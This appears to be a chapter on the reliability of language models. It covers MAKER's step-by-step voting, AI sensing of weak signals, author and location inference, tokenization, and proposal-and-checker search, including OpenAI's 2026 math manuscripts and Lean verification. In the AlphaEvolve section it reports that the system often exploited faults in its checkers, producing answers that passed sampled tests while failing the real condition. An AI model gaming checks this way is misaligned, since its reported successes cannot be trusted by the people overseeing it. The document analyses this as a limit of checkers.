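One way to make long runs reliable is to catch errors at each step before they spread. Computers already depend on error-correcting codes, which detect and repair the bits that sometimes flip in memory chips and communication lines. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to a language model in a system called MAKER.

The test was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks this takes at least 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks take at least 1,048,575. The leading models of 2025 could usually write out the solution for five or six disks, but beyond that their success rate dropped to zero.

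MAKER splits the work into single moves and uses a separate call to the model for each one. Each call receives only the rules, a fixed strategy, the current position and the previous move. It returns the next move and the resulting position, which ordinary software passes to the next call. This way, no call has to process a growing record of earlier moves, the kind of long context that lowered accuracy in the experiments by Du and colleagues.

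MAKER then takes a vote on every move. It requests the same move several times and accepts the first answer to get k more votes than any other. With k = 3, an answer can win by 3 votes to 0, 4 to 1, or 5 to 2.

The software also discards any answer that is in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens before counting the rest. Answers to this task were normally wrong about 0.1% of the time, but those longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time. In one of these long answers, the model treated a disk underneath another as free to move, found three legal moves where the strategy should have left only one, and kept repeating the same reasoning until it reached the length limit.

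The value of voting follows from a short calculation. Suppose the right answer comes up with probability p and a single wrong answer takes all the other votes. This is the worst case, since wrong votes are usually spread over several answers. Consider any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins after j wrong votes. Its probability is p^(k+j) × (1 − p)^j. Swapping right and wrong throughout gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability p^j × (1 − p)^(k+j). The first is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the second, whatever j is. The right answer therefore wins the vote with probability

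1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With p = 0.99 and no voting, the chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right is about 1 in 10^4577. Voting changes this quickly:

| Lead required (k) | Chance that the vote on one move goes wrong | Chance that every move is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 100 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |
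| 5 | 1 in 9.5 billion | 99.99% |

Each vote added to the required lead makes a wrong result about 99 times less likely, so the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. A lead of four takes about 4.1 votes per move on average, because the votes on a move are usually unanimous.

Voting is cheap only because the steps are small. If the software voted on blocks of 1,000 moves, two answers would match only if they agreed on all 1,000. With p = 0.99, almost every attempt would contain an error, and by Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula the run would cost more than 10,000 times as much.

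The real run used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length, because its low price mattered more than the slightly better accuracy of stronger models. Its error rate was low enough for k = 3, and it solved the 20-disk puzzle with no mistakes.

### Where the assumptions fail

The calculation holds only if the right answer is more likely than any wrong one at every step. Where it isn't, voting makes success less likely. If the right answer has a 40% chance and a single wrong answer has 60%, requiring a lead of four votes reduces the chance of success from 40% to about 16%. One such step can make a million-step run fail, even if the average error rate is tiny.

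The run came closest to failing at move 10,241, which took 18 votes to settle. The program wrote each peg as a list from the bottom disk to the top. In the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues print, the model mistook the first number on one peg, 14, for the top disk, which was 2. These answers all made the same illegal move, but they wrote the resulting position in two different ways, which split the wrong votes. Nobody knows why this position was so difficult.

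An earlier check had found no sign of the problem. In two separate runs on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, no move came out wrong both times. But a sample of 10,000 from a million can easily miss a fault that affects only a handful of moves. In the full run, the first two votes were both wrong more often than they would be if errors were independent, especially when the software accepted long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the question between votes or using different models, so that the votes share fewer mistakes.

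MAKER also needs someone to supply the steps. A simple strategy determines every move in this puzzle, and Meyerson and colleagues put it in the instructions. They distinguished execution (carrying out a known plan) from insight (finding the plan), and tested only execution. Few projects at work arrive as a list of small steps. For example, an accountant closing a company's books may find halfway through that two subsidiaries recorded the same sale differently, and has to decide what to do next.

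Even when the steps of a task are known, voting among repeated answers to a step may not work, because the answers can be hard to compare. Two good opening paragraphs for a letter will hardly ever match word for word, so counting identical answers won't select one. Another model could judge whether two answers are equivalent, but its inconsistency would then add to the error rate.

Meyerson and colleagues have begun to remove the fixed plan. In a second experiment, GPT-4.1 mini also proposed how to split each problem into two simpler ones and voted on the proposals. It scored 100% on five-digit multiplication and 95% on six-digit, well above a single call to the same model. Multiplication still has one right answer and well-known ways to divide it up, so this is a modest step towards open-ended work.

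### Letting the model write a program

The obvious objection to MAKER is that a few lines of code can solve the Towers of Hanoi. The program alternates between moving the smallest disk one peg clockwise and making the only other legal move, and an ordinary laptop can list all 1,048,575 moves in seconds. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this, but say they chose the puzzle to measure how reliably a model carries out steps.

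When a program can do the task, writing one is nearly always better than having the model carry out the steps itself. The model only has to get the code right, and the processor then repeats the steps exactly, so p^s no longer matters. Someone can test the program on three disks, which takes seven moves, before running it on 20. But a mistake in the code affects every case it applies to, and a test on three disks can miss a fault that appears only with an even number of disks. In mathematics, machine-checked proofs give similar protection against errors because software verifies each step.

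A program needs a rule that someone can state in advance and data that a machine can read, which are close to Meehl's conditions for a formula. Language models have made more kinds of data readable, and Recht gives the example of health records. A model can put the facts from a doctor's notes into fixed fields, and a formula can then combine them in the same way for every patient. Kuncel and colleagues' results suggest the same division of labour for people, who would use judgement to collect the evidence and a fixed rule to weigh it.

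Splitting the work between a model and a program also limits how much errors compound. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 claim letters, and a model copies the date, the amount and the type of damage from each one while a program applies the policy rules and adds up the payments. If the model misreads one letter in 1,000, about ten claims come out wrong. The others are unaffected, because no claim depends on the one before it.

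## Sensing weak signals, and what the model cannot perceive

In 1951, Fitts and colleagues listed detecting faint light and sound, and perceiving patterns, among the things people did better than machines. Machines have since overtaken people at some of this work. Instruments record signals that human senses can't detect, such as X-rays, and statistical methods find patterns in visible images that are too faint for people to notice.

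A computed tomography (CT) scanner measures how strongly each point in the body absorbs X-rays, usually on a scale of about 4,000 levels. Nobody can tell 4,000 shades of grey apart on a screen, so a radiologist looks at one part of the scale at a time. Software can work directly on the recorded numbers and compare the texture of one patient's organ with that of the same organ in hundreds of other patients.

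Statistical methods gain their advantage by adding up weak clues. Suppose some measurement of the eye is, on average, a tenth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how much individuals differ) higher in men than in women. Guessing a person's sex from that measurement alone is right about 52% of the time. If a program adds up n independent measurements of this kind, the gap between the sexes grows to 0.1 × √n standard deviations. The guess is then right about 69% of the time with 100 measurements and 94% with 1,000. Real measurements carry overlapping information, so the gain from combining them is smaller.

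Finding such clues takes a lot of data. A researcher needs about 800 men and 800 women before a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation between them is twice its standard error. A doctor may see that many patients but doesn't measure a thousand features of each.

### Retinal photographs

The best-known example is predicting a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (2021), Korot, Pontikos and colleagues trained a neural network on photographs from 84,743 people. Given one man's photograph and one woman's, it correctly identified which was which 93% of the time. An earlier network had reached 97% with about ten times as many images. Eye specialists had not known of any difference they could use, and according to *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific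 patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025), ophthalmologists can't tell the sexes apart from these photographs better than chance.

The network's accuracy was 86.5% on new photographs from the same collection, but 78.6% on 252 patients at a London eye hospital. Among the hospital patients, it was right for 85.4% of those with a healthy fovea (the centre of the retina) and 69.4% of those with a damaged one.

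People did poorly partly because they did not know what to look for. Researchers have since found that blood vessels in male retinas are longer and have more branches, among other differences. Ophthalmologists who had done no better than chance improved significantly after learning these signs.

### Cancers that radiologists miss

The retina result has no medical use because sex is easy to look up, but finding cancer early does. *Next-generation AI for visually occult pancreatic cancer detection in a low-prevalence setting* (2026) tested a system called REDMOD on CT scans taken before pancreatic cancer was diagnosed. The researchers trained it on 969 people and tested it on 493 others, 63 of whom later developed the disease. It flagged 73.0% of the 63, a median of 475 days before diagnosis, while radiologists flagged 38.9%. For scans taken more than two years before diagnosis, the figures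 were 68% and 23%. Most of the system's predictive power came from fine differences in texture.

The choice of scans favoured the machine. According to BMJ Group, which publishes the study's journal, *Gut*, radiologists had originally judged all the scans from people later diagnosed with cancer to be free of it. The test therefore left out every tumour that a radiologist had spotted at the time. The result shows that software can find some cancers that radiologists miss, but not that it finds more cancers overall.

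False alarms are the larger obstacle to using REDMOD. In an independent group of 539 people without the disease, it cleared 81.3%. If doctors scanned 10,000 people, 100 of whom were developing pancreatic cancer, at these rates the system would flag 73 of the 100 and about 1,850 healthy people, so about one flagged person in 26 would have the disease. The researchers want to test it next in people at higher risk, such as those with unexplained weight loss and newly diagnosed diabetes.

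Breast screening has stronger evidence, because a Swedish trial called MASAI assigned 105,934 women at random to one of two procedures. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, software decided whether a scan needed one radiologist or two and marked suspicious areas for them. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results:

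| | With AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The radiologists using AI found more cancers without raising more false alarms. The difference in the last row could easily be due to chance, but the trial was designed only to check that AI support was not appreciably worse on that measure. An earlier analysis, which *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* summarises, found that AI support cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

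*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) compares software alone with radiologists, which MASAI doesn't do, using 115,973 past mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. Google's system found 54.1% of the cancers, against 43.7% for the first radiologist to read each scan, but it correctly cleared slightly fewer healthy women (94.3% against 95.2%). These detection rates are lower than the Swedish ones, probably because the study followed women for 39 months and counted cancers that appeared long after the scan. When the researchers ran the system at 12 hospital sites, they had to reset the score at which it flags a scan because the new images differed too much from the old ones.

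### Inferring who wrote a text

A language model that reads only text has no sense organs, so its version of sensing is inferring facts the writer didn't state. Pretraining encourages this, because knowing something about the writer makes the next token easier to predict. For example, "milligrams" is more likely to follow "I gave him five" if the writer is a nurse.

Recent models can often tell who wrote a text. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 15,136 anonymous reviews of papers submitted to a 2020 machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public. One researcher, who had helped run the conference, did all the work on these reviews without showing them to the others. Each model saw a single review, with no list of candidates and no web access. Claude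 Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer out of 3,342 for 55% of the reviews.

It also named the right account for 31% of recent Reddit comments. Its accuracy ranged from 79% in a C++ forum to 13% in an anthropology forum. Its stated confidence helped predict whether it was right. On recently published texts, it gave a confidence of at least 25% for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those answers were correct.

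A model's ability to recognise a writer's style depends on what it remembers about the writer, and it can't recognise the style of someone whose writing it has never seen. Claude Opus 5.5 named the author of 92% of stories by writers it rated as well known to it, and of none of the 91 stories by writers it didn't know. Longer reasoning helped most with writers between these extremes. For Reddit users whom Fable 5.2 rated a little familiar, accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning effort to 38% at the highest, much as reasoning helped models recall rare facts in the tests by Calderon and colleagues.

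Recognising that a machine wrote a text doesn't require knowing an individual author, and leading models now do it about as well as software trained to do it. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97% of fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human-written texts.

To compare models with people, Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, gave models and 20 graduate researchers the titles and abstracts of papers, each with five possible authors. Qwen2.5-72B ranked the true author first 42% of the time, against 11% for the researchers. The human baseline is weak, because a random guess would be right 20% of the time. Each researcher also judged only five papers, all on machine learning, while the models judged more than 12,000 papers from many fields. Still, the result shows that a paper's subject and framing hold clues to its author even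 when there is very little text.

### Personal details and locations

Models can also estimate personal details from what people post. In *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* (2026), three models identified social media users' interests with 69% to 76% accuracy, their broad occupational groups with 68% to 78%, and narrower occupational groups with 56% to 62%. The study doesn't show whether an attentive human reader would do better.

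These inferences rely on what is typical of a group, so they are least reliable for atypical people. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) examined a case chosen to contradict the stereotype. Six leading models misjudged the writer's age, and their stated confidence didn't match their accuracy. The paper also cites an audit of eleven models that were much better at attributing quotations to speakers from some racial and gender groups than from others.

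GeoGuessr is an online game in which players work out where a street photograph was taken. *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) tested models against three players from the game's top division, including the 2025 world champion. The players named the right country for 90% to 97% of the scenes, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did so for 91%. That model is far from the newest, so the players' lead may have disappeared since.

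The models were worse at saying what in the picture pointed to the country. Talreja and colleagues scored each explanation, out of 100, by how well it matched one that an expert had written. The experts' explanations averaged 57 when compared with each other, and the best model scored 44. Some small open models scored only a little better than a program that was given the location but not the photograph and invented its evidence. The models tended to pick a country first and then list features in support, some of which weren't in the picture.

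In *Not Where You Think* (2026), a system built on Gemini 3 Flash placed half of its test photographs within about 9 km of the right spot, but its average error was 521 km because a few guesses were on the wrong side of the world. Models can also estimate location from sound. In *The Sonar Moment* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro had a median error of 480 km when given only an audio recording, compared with about 10,000 km for random guesses.

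### What experts do but can't explain

Experts often can't explain how they make decisions. Researchers call this unspoken skill tacit knowledge, and the philosopher Michael Polanyi summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". A model that is good at inferring unstated facts might recover some of this knowledge from records of what experts do.

Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tried this with mathematics tutoring. They gave GPT-4o 320 short exchanges in which a pupil made a mistake, each with one reply by a novice tutor and one by an expert. The model wrote out the steps that experts seemed to follow. The comparison was a three-step guide that others had developed from interviews with four expert tutors. GPT-4o then used each set of instructions to reply to new pupils' mistakes, and the replies were scored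 from 0 to 10 for being useful, caring and human-sounding.

Replies based on the model's instructions scored 0.25 points higher on average than those based on the interviews. The instructions also helped people. Novices scored 0.84 points below experts without guidance, 0.43 below with the interview guide, and about the same as experts with the model's instructions.

The gain was mostly in kindness, and the difference in usefulness wasn't statistically significant. The model's second step told tutors to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort, while the interview guide listed encouragement as one of ten possible strategies. General advice on correcting students, taken from college websites, produced replies that scored about as well overall but were less useful. GPT-4o itself scored the replies, and its ranking agreed fairly well with that of eight experienced tutors (a correlation of 0.71).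 The experiment is good evidence that a model can notice a habit that experts forget to mention, and weaker evidence that it can recover the harder parts of their skill.

### What tokens hide

Software converts text into numbered tokens before a language model receives it, so the model gets only the numbers, not the letters. Suppose the software splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry", which are tokens 496, 675 and 15,717. A child who can read counts the r's by looking at the word, but the model has to have learned that token 496 contains one r, token 675 none and token 15,717 two. The numbers don't show this, so the model can learn it only from text that happens to discuss spelling, such as dictionaries and lists of rhymes.

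Current models get around the problem by first spelling the word out, so that each letter becomes a separate token they can count. Those with access to tools can instead run code that counts the letters exactly. Separating the letters helps for the same reason that putting spaces between digits helped a small model multiply. The weakness is most likely to remain when a model has to answer immediately or when nothing in the question suggests that spelling matters.

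Tokens hide layout too. In a crossword stored as text, with 15 squares to a row, the letter above any square is always 16 characters earlier, counting the line break. But one row may take six tokens and the next eleven, so the model can't find that letter by looking back a fixed number of tokens. Giving each square a row and column number solves this, as does handing the grid to a program.

### Pictures that people find easy

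Many language models now also accept images. Software cuts each image into small squares, and a neural network turns each square into a list of numbers that the model processes along with the words. The model has no access to detail lost in this conversion.

Visual tests can overstate what a model sees, because the wording of a question sometimes gives away the answer. *HumanSightBench* (2026) therefore uses seven kinds of task that ordinary people solve reliably and that general knowledge doesn't help with. It found consistent weaknesses in the models it tested.

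*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) compares people and models in more detail, on 13 tasks about three-dimensional scenes. People did better on nine of them. The widest gap was on a task about the distribution of colours, where people scored 93.3% and the best of four leading models scored about 6%. On another task, the best open model scored 26.7 points higher than people. Tasks that were hard for people were no more likely to be hard for models, although 13 tasks are too few to measure this well. The study compared people with whichever model did best on each task, so any single model would have looked worse overall.

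A neural network can tell a man's retina from a woman's because it learned that one task from tens of thousands of labelled photographs. A general model has to answer questions about unfamiliar scenes without that kind of practice, so a leading language model can still fail at a question about colours.

These results fit Moravec's paradox, that what is easy for people is often hard for machines. Moravec argued that this is why: evolution had hundreds of millions of years to improve sight and movement, while abstract reasoning is recent. People see and move without noticing how much work their brains do. They also can't describe how they do it, so the text that language models learn from contains little about it.

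The robots of 2026 weaken the paradox, but Gobano's towel-folding machine and the sprinter Tiangong Ultra both succeeded in settings with little variation. The paradox therefore remains a good guide to everyday tasks in which objects and surroundings keep changing.

### When the answer is not in the input

Some failures come from missing information in the input rather than from poor perception. One example is predicting how a difficult moment in a classroom will turn out. In *Edustories*, Štefánik, Nehyba and colleagues (2026) collected 1,492 accounts by trainee teachers in Czech schools. Each describes a problem with a pupil, the pupil's background, what the teacher did and the outcome. They removed the outcome and asked six language models to predict whether the teacher's response had failed, worked partly or for a short time, or worked in the long term. Five education experts assessed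 310 of the cases.

The best model, Qwen-3-30B, predicted the recorded outcome with an accuracy of 0.580, within the experts' range of 0.573 to 0.642. The other five models did worse than every expert. Always predicting long-term success, the most common outcome, would have scored about 0.45. The experts were much better than the models at recognising long-term successes, which the models often confused with short-term ones.

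The experts read the same written accounts and agreed with each other about 83% of the time, but none matched the recorded outcome in more than 64.2% of cases, which suggests that the accounts left out much of what mattered. When cases with identical descriptions end differently, even the best possible predictions are sometimes wrong, and the same noise ceiling limits forecasters.

Other features of the study could have lowered the scores. The trainees judged the results of their own actions, and may have been too kind or too harsh. The experts rated how appropriate each response was, and the researchers converted these ratings into predictions, so an expert who approved of a sensible response was marked wrong if it happened to fail. Štefánik and colleagues tested only open models with fewer than 100 billion weights. A stronger model might well match the best expert, but no model can recover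 a fact that the account neither states nor implies.

People on the spot can collect more evidence. A teacher may notice that a pupil has stopped eating lunch with friends, and ask why. A model that has only the written account would have to ask the teacher, who may not have noticed the change.

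## Exhaustive search with a checker

Both players in a chess game can see every piece and know every rule, so the player who works out more of the consequences usually wins. A machine can do this by going through possibilities one after another, as long as it has some way to tell good results from bad ones.

### Looking ahead in chess

A chess program needs a list of the legal moves and a way to score a position. The simplest score adds up the pieces, counting a queen as nine pawns and a rook as five. The program tries each move in memory, then each possible reply, each answer to that reply and so on, and scores the positions it reaches. It assumes the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the program. Suppose its queen can take a pawn. The score is +1 if the program stops there, but −8 if it searches one move further and finds that another pawn can take the queen.

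A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking eight plies ahead (a ply is one move by one player) means scoring 35⁸ positions, or about 2.3 trillion. Alpha-beta pruning skips most of them. Suppose the program has found that one move leads to an even game. If the first reply it tries to another move wins the opponent a rook, it can drop that move without trying the remaining replies. If the program always tries the best moves first, eight plies take about 2 × 35⁴ positions, or 3 million. Belle, a chess machine that from 1980 often beat masters, examined about 100,000 positions a second, so it could get through 3 million in 30 seconds.

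IBM's Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second when it beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In 2009 a program on a mobile phone won a tournament in Buenos Aires with a slightly higher performance rating than Deep Blue's while examining fewer than 20,000 positions a second. Ratings from a few games against different opponents are only roughly comparable, but the phone did about as well with a ten-thousandth of the search speed because programmers had become much better at scoring positions and choosing which lines to follow.

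### Why Go took longer

Go has about 250 legal moves in a typical position. Searching eight plies with perfect pruning would mean examining about 7.8 billion positions, which would have taken Belle 22 hours for one move.

Scoring a position was the harder problem. All Go stones are worth the same, and whether a group of stones is strong or doomed may depend on a fight that ends 50 moves later, so counting stones halfway through a game is a poor way to predict who will win.

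DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the leading professional Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016, used neural networks to guide its search. One network learned from expert games which moves a strong player would consider, so the search could ignore most of the roughly 250 legal moves in a typical Go position. Another estimated who was winning. In an earlier match against a European champion, AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had in its chess match against Kasparov.

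### Proposals and a checker

Language models can work with a checker in a similar way outside games. The model proposes an answer, and the checker, a separate program, accepts or rejects it. The checker may be a set of tests for code, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, or a few lines of arithmetic.

Searching for answers and checking them by computer dates back to the start of artificial intelligence. According to *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (2024), the first AI program was Newell and Simon's Logic Theorist of 1956, which proved 38 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a classic work on the foundations of mathematics. Computers could already verify proof steps exactly, but they lacked a good source of steps to try, which language models now provide.

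A model with a perfect checker can be useful even if it is nearly always wrong. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each independent attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% after 100 attempts, 63% after 1,000 and more than 99% after 5,000. A person with that success rate would give up long before 5,000 attempts.

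An imperfect checker changes this. Suppose it passes every right answer but also a share q of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is then

p / (p + (1 − p)q)

If each attempt has probability p = 0.001 of being right, about 100 of 100,000 attempts are right. A checker that accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones accepts those 100 and about 999 wrong ones, so only about 9% of the accepted answers are right. More attempts don't raise this share, because they add right and wrong answers in the same proportion.

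| Share of attempts that are right | Accepted answers that are right if q = 1% | If q = 0.1% | If q = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 92% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 9% |

A checker that is good enough for easy problems can therefore be useless for hard ones. A trustworthy checker has to pass wrong answers much less often than the model produces right ones.

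The formula for repeated attempts also assumes that the attempts are independent and that p is the same for each. Suppose a model solves one problem in 10% of its attempts and never solves 99 others, so its average success rate is 0.1%. A thousand attempts at each problem will almost certainly solve only the first, or 1% of the problems, whereas the formula predicts 63%. Attempts at the same problem can also be correlated, because copies of a model share its false beliefs, and all thousand may avoid the one route that works.

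### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's FunSearch, published in 2023, uses the checker's score to guide the next proposal. Its best-known problem is to choose as many points as possible from a grid with three positions along each dimension, without any three lying on a straight line, where lines may wrap around the edges. In eight dimensions the grid has 3⁸ = 6,561 points, so there are 2⁶⁵⁶¹ possible selections, a number with nearly 2,000 digits.

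The researchers wrote a short program that goes through the points in order of priority and keeps each one unless it would complete a line. They left out the function that sets the priorities and had a language model write it. A computer ran each version and scored it by the number of points it kept. FunSearch then put some of the best versions into the model's next prompt and asked for a better one. It also kept several groups of programs separate, so that one early success couldn't crowd out other approaches.

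The loop produced a set of 512 points, up from the previous record of 496. A proposal could be poor, but the fixed part of the program ensured that no set contained a line. Because the score was a number, the system could build on a version that kept 490 points but did not beat the record.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, applies the same loop to whole programs and uses stronger models. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method. On more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known result in about three-quarters and improved on it in about a fifth.

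In November 2025 the mathematician Terence Tao and three colleagues reported testing AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. The system often exploited faults in their checkers. For example, if a checker tested a condition only at sample points, the system might find an answer that met the condition at those points but not between them. The 1% in the earlier calculation is therefore optimistic when the checker's score guides the search, because the search moves towards answers that the checker wrongly accepts.

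Finding one good example is also a limited success. When AlphaEvolve's 48-step method is applied repeatedly to larger grids, the work for an n × n grid grows roughly as n^2.79, against n^2.81 for Strassen's method. In October 2026 OpenAI released a method that lowers the exponent to 2.25. According to thezvi, in *New Math from OpenAI*, nobody has yet found a case where it is faster in practice, but it required a proof about grids of every size, which no amount of testing on particular grids could supply.

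### How software checks a proof

For general statements, the checker is a program that checks proofs. As Mehta describes in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, someone rewrites the proof in a programming language called Lean, and software verifies it line by line. If every line follows from earlier ones, the proof is logically sound, even if it is strange or badly written.

Rewriting proofs in Lean used to be the obstacle, because a Lean proof can't skip any steps. The startup Axiom Math used AI agents to translate the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages on algebra and geometry, into about 16 million lines of Lean, or about 2,100 lines per page. Models now formalise their own proofs too. OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to find its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and another 17 hours to formalise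 and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

Lean guarantees that the code proves the statement written in it, but people still have to check that this is the statement they care about. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and colleagues found that the Lean version of the Navier–Stokes proof doesn't correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks the code probably solves the problem, but by a different argument from the paper's.

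A mismatch between the formal statement and the original question can matter more. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense. Whether the theory exists is part of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. A critical blog post, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, points out that the official description of the prize excludes the weak kind of existence that OpenAI's code establishes, unless a proof also shows further properties. Lean had checked the proof correctly, but the result did not solve the prize problem.

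### OpenAI's October 2026 release

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 mathematical problems. The company had posed roughly 4,000 problems, so the model solved or made progress on about 9% of them. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results came from one fixed procedure and took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing each.

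Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI described 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. They estimate very roughly that each result cost between $100 and $1,000. The cost of a success should also include the failed attempts. If these took as long as the successful ones, each success took about 32 hours of computing and cost up to about $11,000, which is still much less than the cost of employing a mathematician for a year.

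According to a November count by the Xena Project, which promotes Lean among mathematicians, about 42% of the main results and about 45% of the papers came with Lean code at release. Human readers had to check the rest, and problems appeared within a day. OpenAI withdrew three papers, none of which had a Lean proof, because of a sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error broke an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 other papers, though Leech and colleagues note that repairs are normal in advanced mathematics.

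People can't check results as fast as the model produces them. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory, and considered seven relevant. Only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the papers to be right or repairable but worries about those without Lean proofs. He also asks OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

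That record would help explain the 9%. Several mathematicians suspect that the model itself came up with some of the questions, which were very specific or contradicted what experts believed. A list that includes such questions may contain many that suit the model. If so, its success rate on the list would be a poor guide to how well it does on problems that people choose.

### Many attempts or new ideas

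Trying 4,000 problems is an advantage in itself. A mathematician with a 9% chance on any given problem would probably spend years on one and fail. A model with the same chance on each problem can try them all and expect hundreds of successes.

The solutions might still contain little that is new. Scientific American reported that, according to experts, the two most exciting results in an earlier OpenAI release, from August, reused ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. A model trained on nearly everything written could solve many problems by applying a known method to a question nobody had tried it on. One of the most celebrated results in October concerned the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spaced. According to Leech and colleagues, that paper presents its contribution as making two existing methods work together. If so, nobody had managed to combine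 them before, and the result astonished specialists.

The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is stronger evidence of new ideas. The conjecture is about problems such as dividing a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A standard method always finds a division with at least about 88% as many links between the groups as the best division has. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing a higher percentage is as hard as finding the best division exactly, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that.

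Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, read the proof on the evening OpenAI released it. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quotes her messages in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". A code here is a way of writing information with built-in redundancy, and the test detects whether someone has tampered with it. The proof used neither of the standard constructions from earlier work, the long code and the short code. She also said the paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help.

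Her messages record a first impression, and she still thought a more natural proof might exist. But she didn't recognise a familiar method in this proof, and she was one of the people best placed to do so. The proof has a Lean certificate, so its strangeness is no reason to doubt it.

Other results are harder to explain as searches through cases. Only 78 of the 372 problems (21%) ended in a counterexample, a single case that disproves a general claim. Most of the others needed an argument covering infinitely many cases. Even a counterexample can require a new idea. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) called the result innovative because it used ideas from a distant field, and reported that human mathematicians substantially improved on it within weeks.

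The psychologist Gary Marcus (2026) objects in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* that OpenAI hasn't described its procedure, so outsiders can't tell whether the system is generally more capable or has only benefited from Lean in a field where software can verify answers. This uncertainty matters less for conclusions about mathematics than for conclusions about law or medicine.

In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an exact claim about the zeta function, that he had found with Claude. Others confirmed that the Lean code was valid, so mathematicians knew that the hypothesis was true before they understood why. Alpöge described the original code as full of garbage, and Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that the people who checked it then shortened it to 300,000 lines, and in one version to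 76,000.

### The elliptic curve records

Searches for elliptic curves of high rank show how much a good method still matters. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ + Ax + B. A line through two points whose coordinates are fractions usually meets the curve at a third such point, so a few of these points can generate infinitely many others. The rank is the number of independent points needed to generate all of them, apart from a finite number of leftovers.

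| Rank at least | Date | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | 2006 | Noam Elkies |
| 29 | August 2024 | Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun |
| 30 | 20 August 2026 | Levent Alpöge and Ava Howell, with Claude |
| 31 | 23 August 2026 | Alpöge and Howell, with Claude |
| 32 | October 2026 | Elkies, Klagsbrun and Samuel Li |

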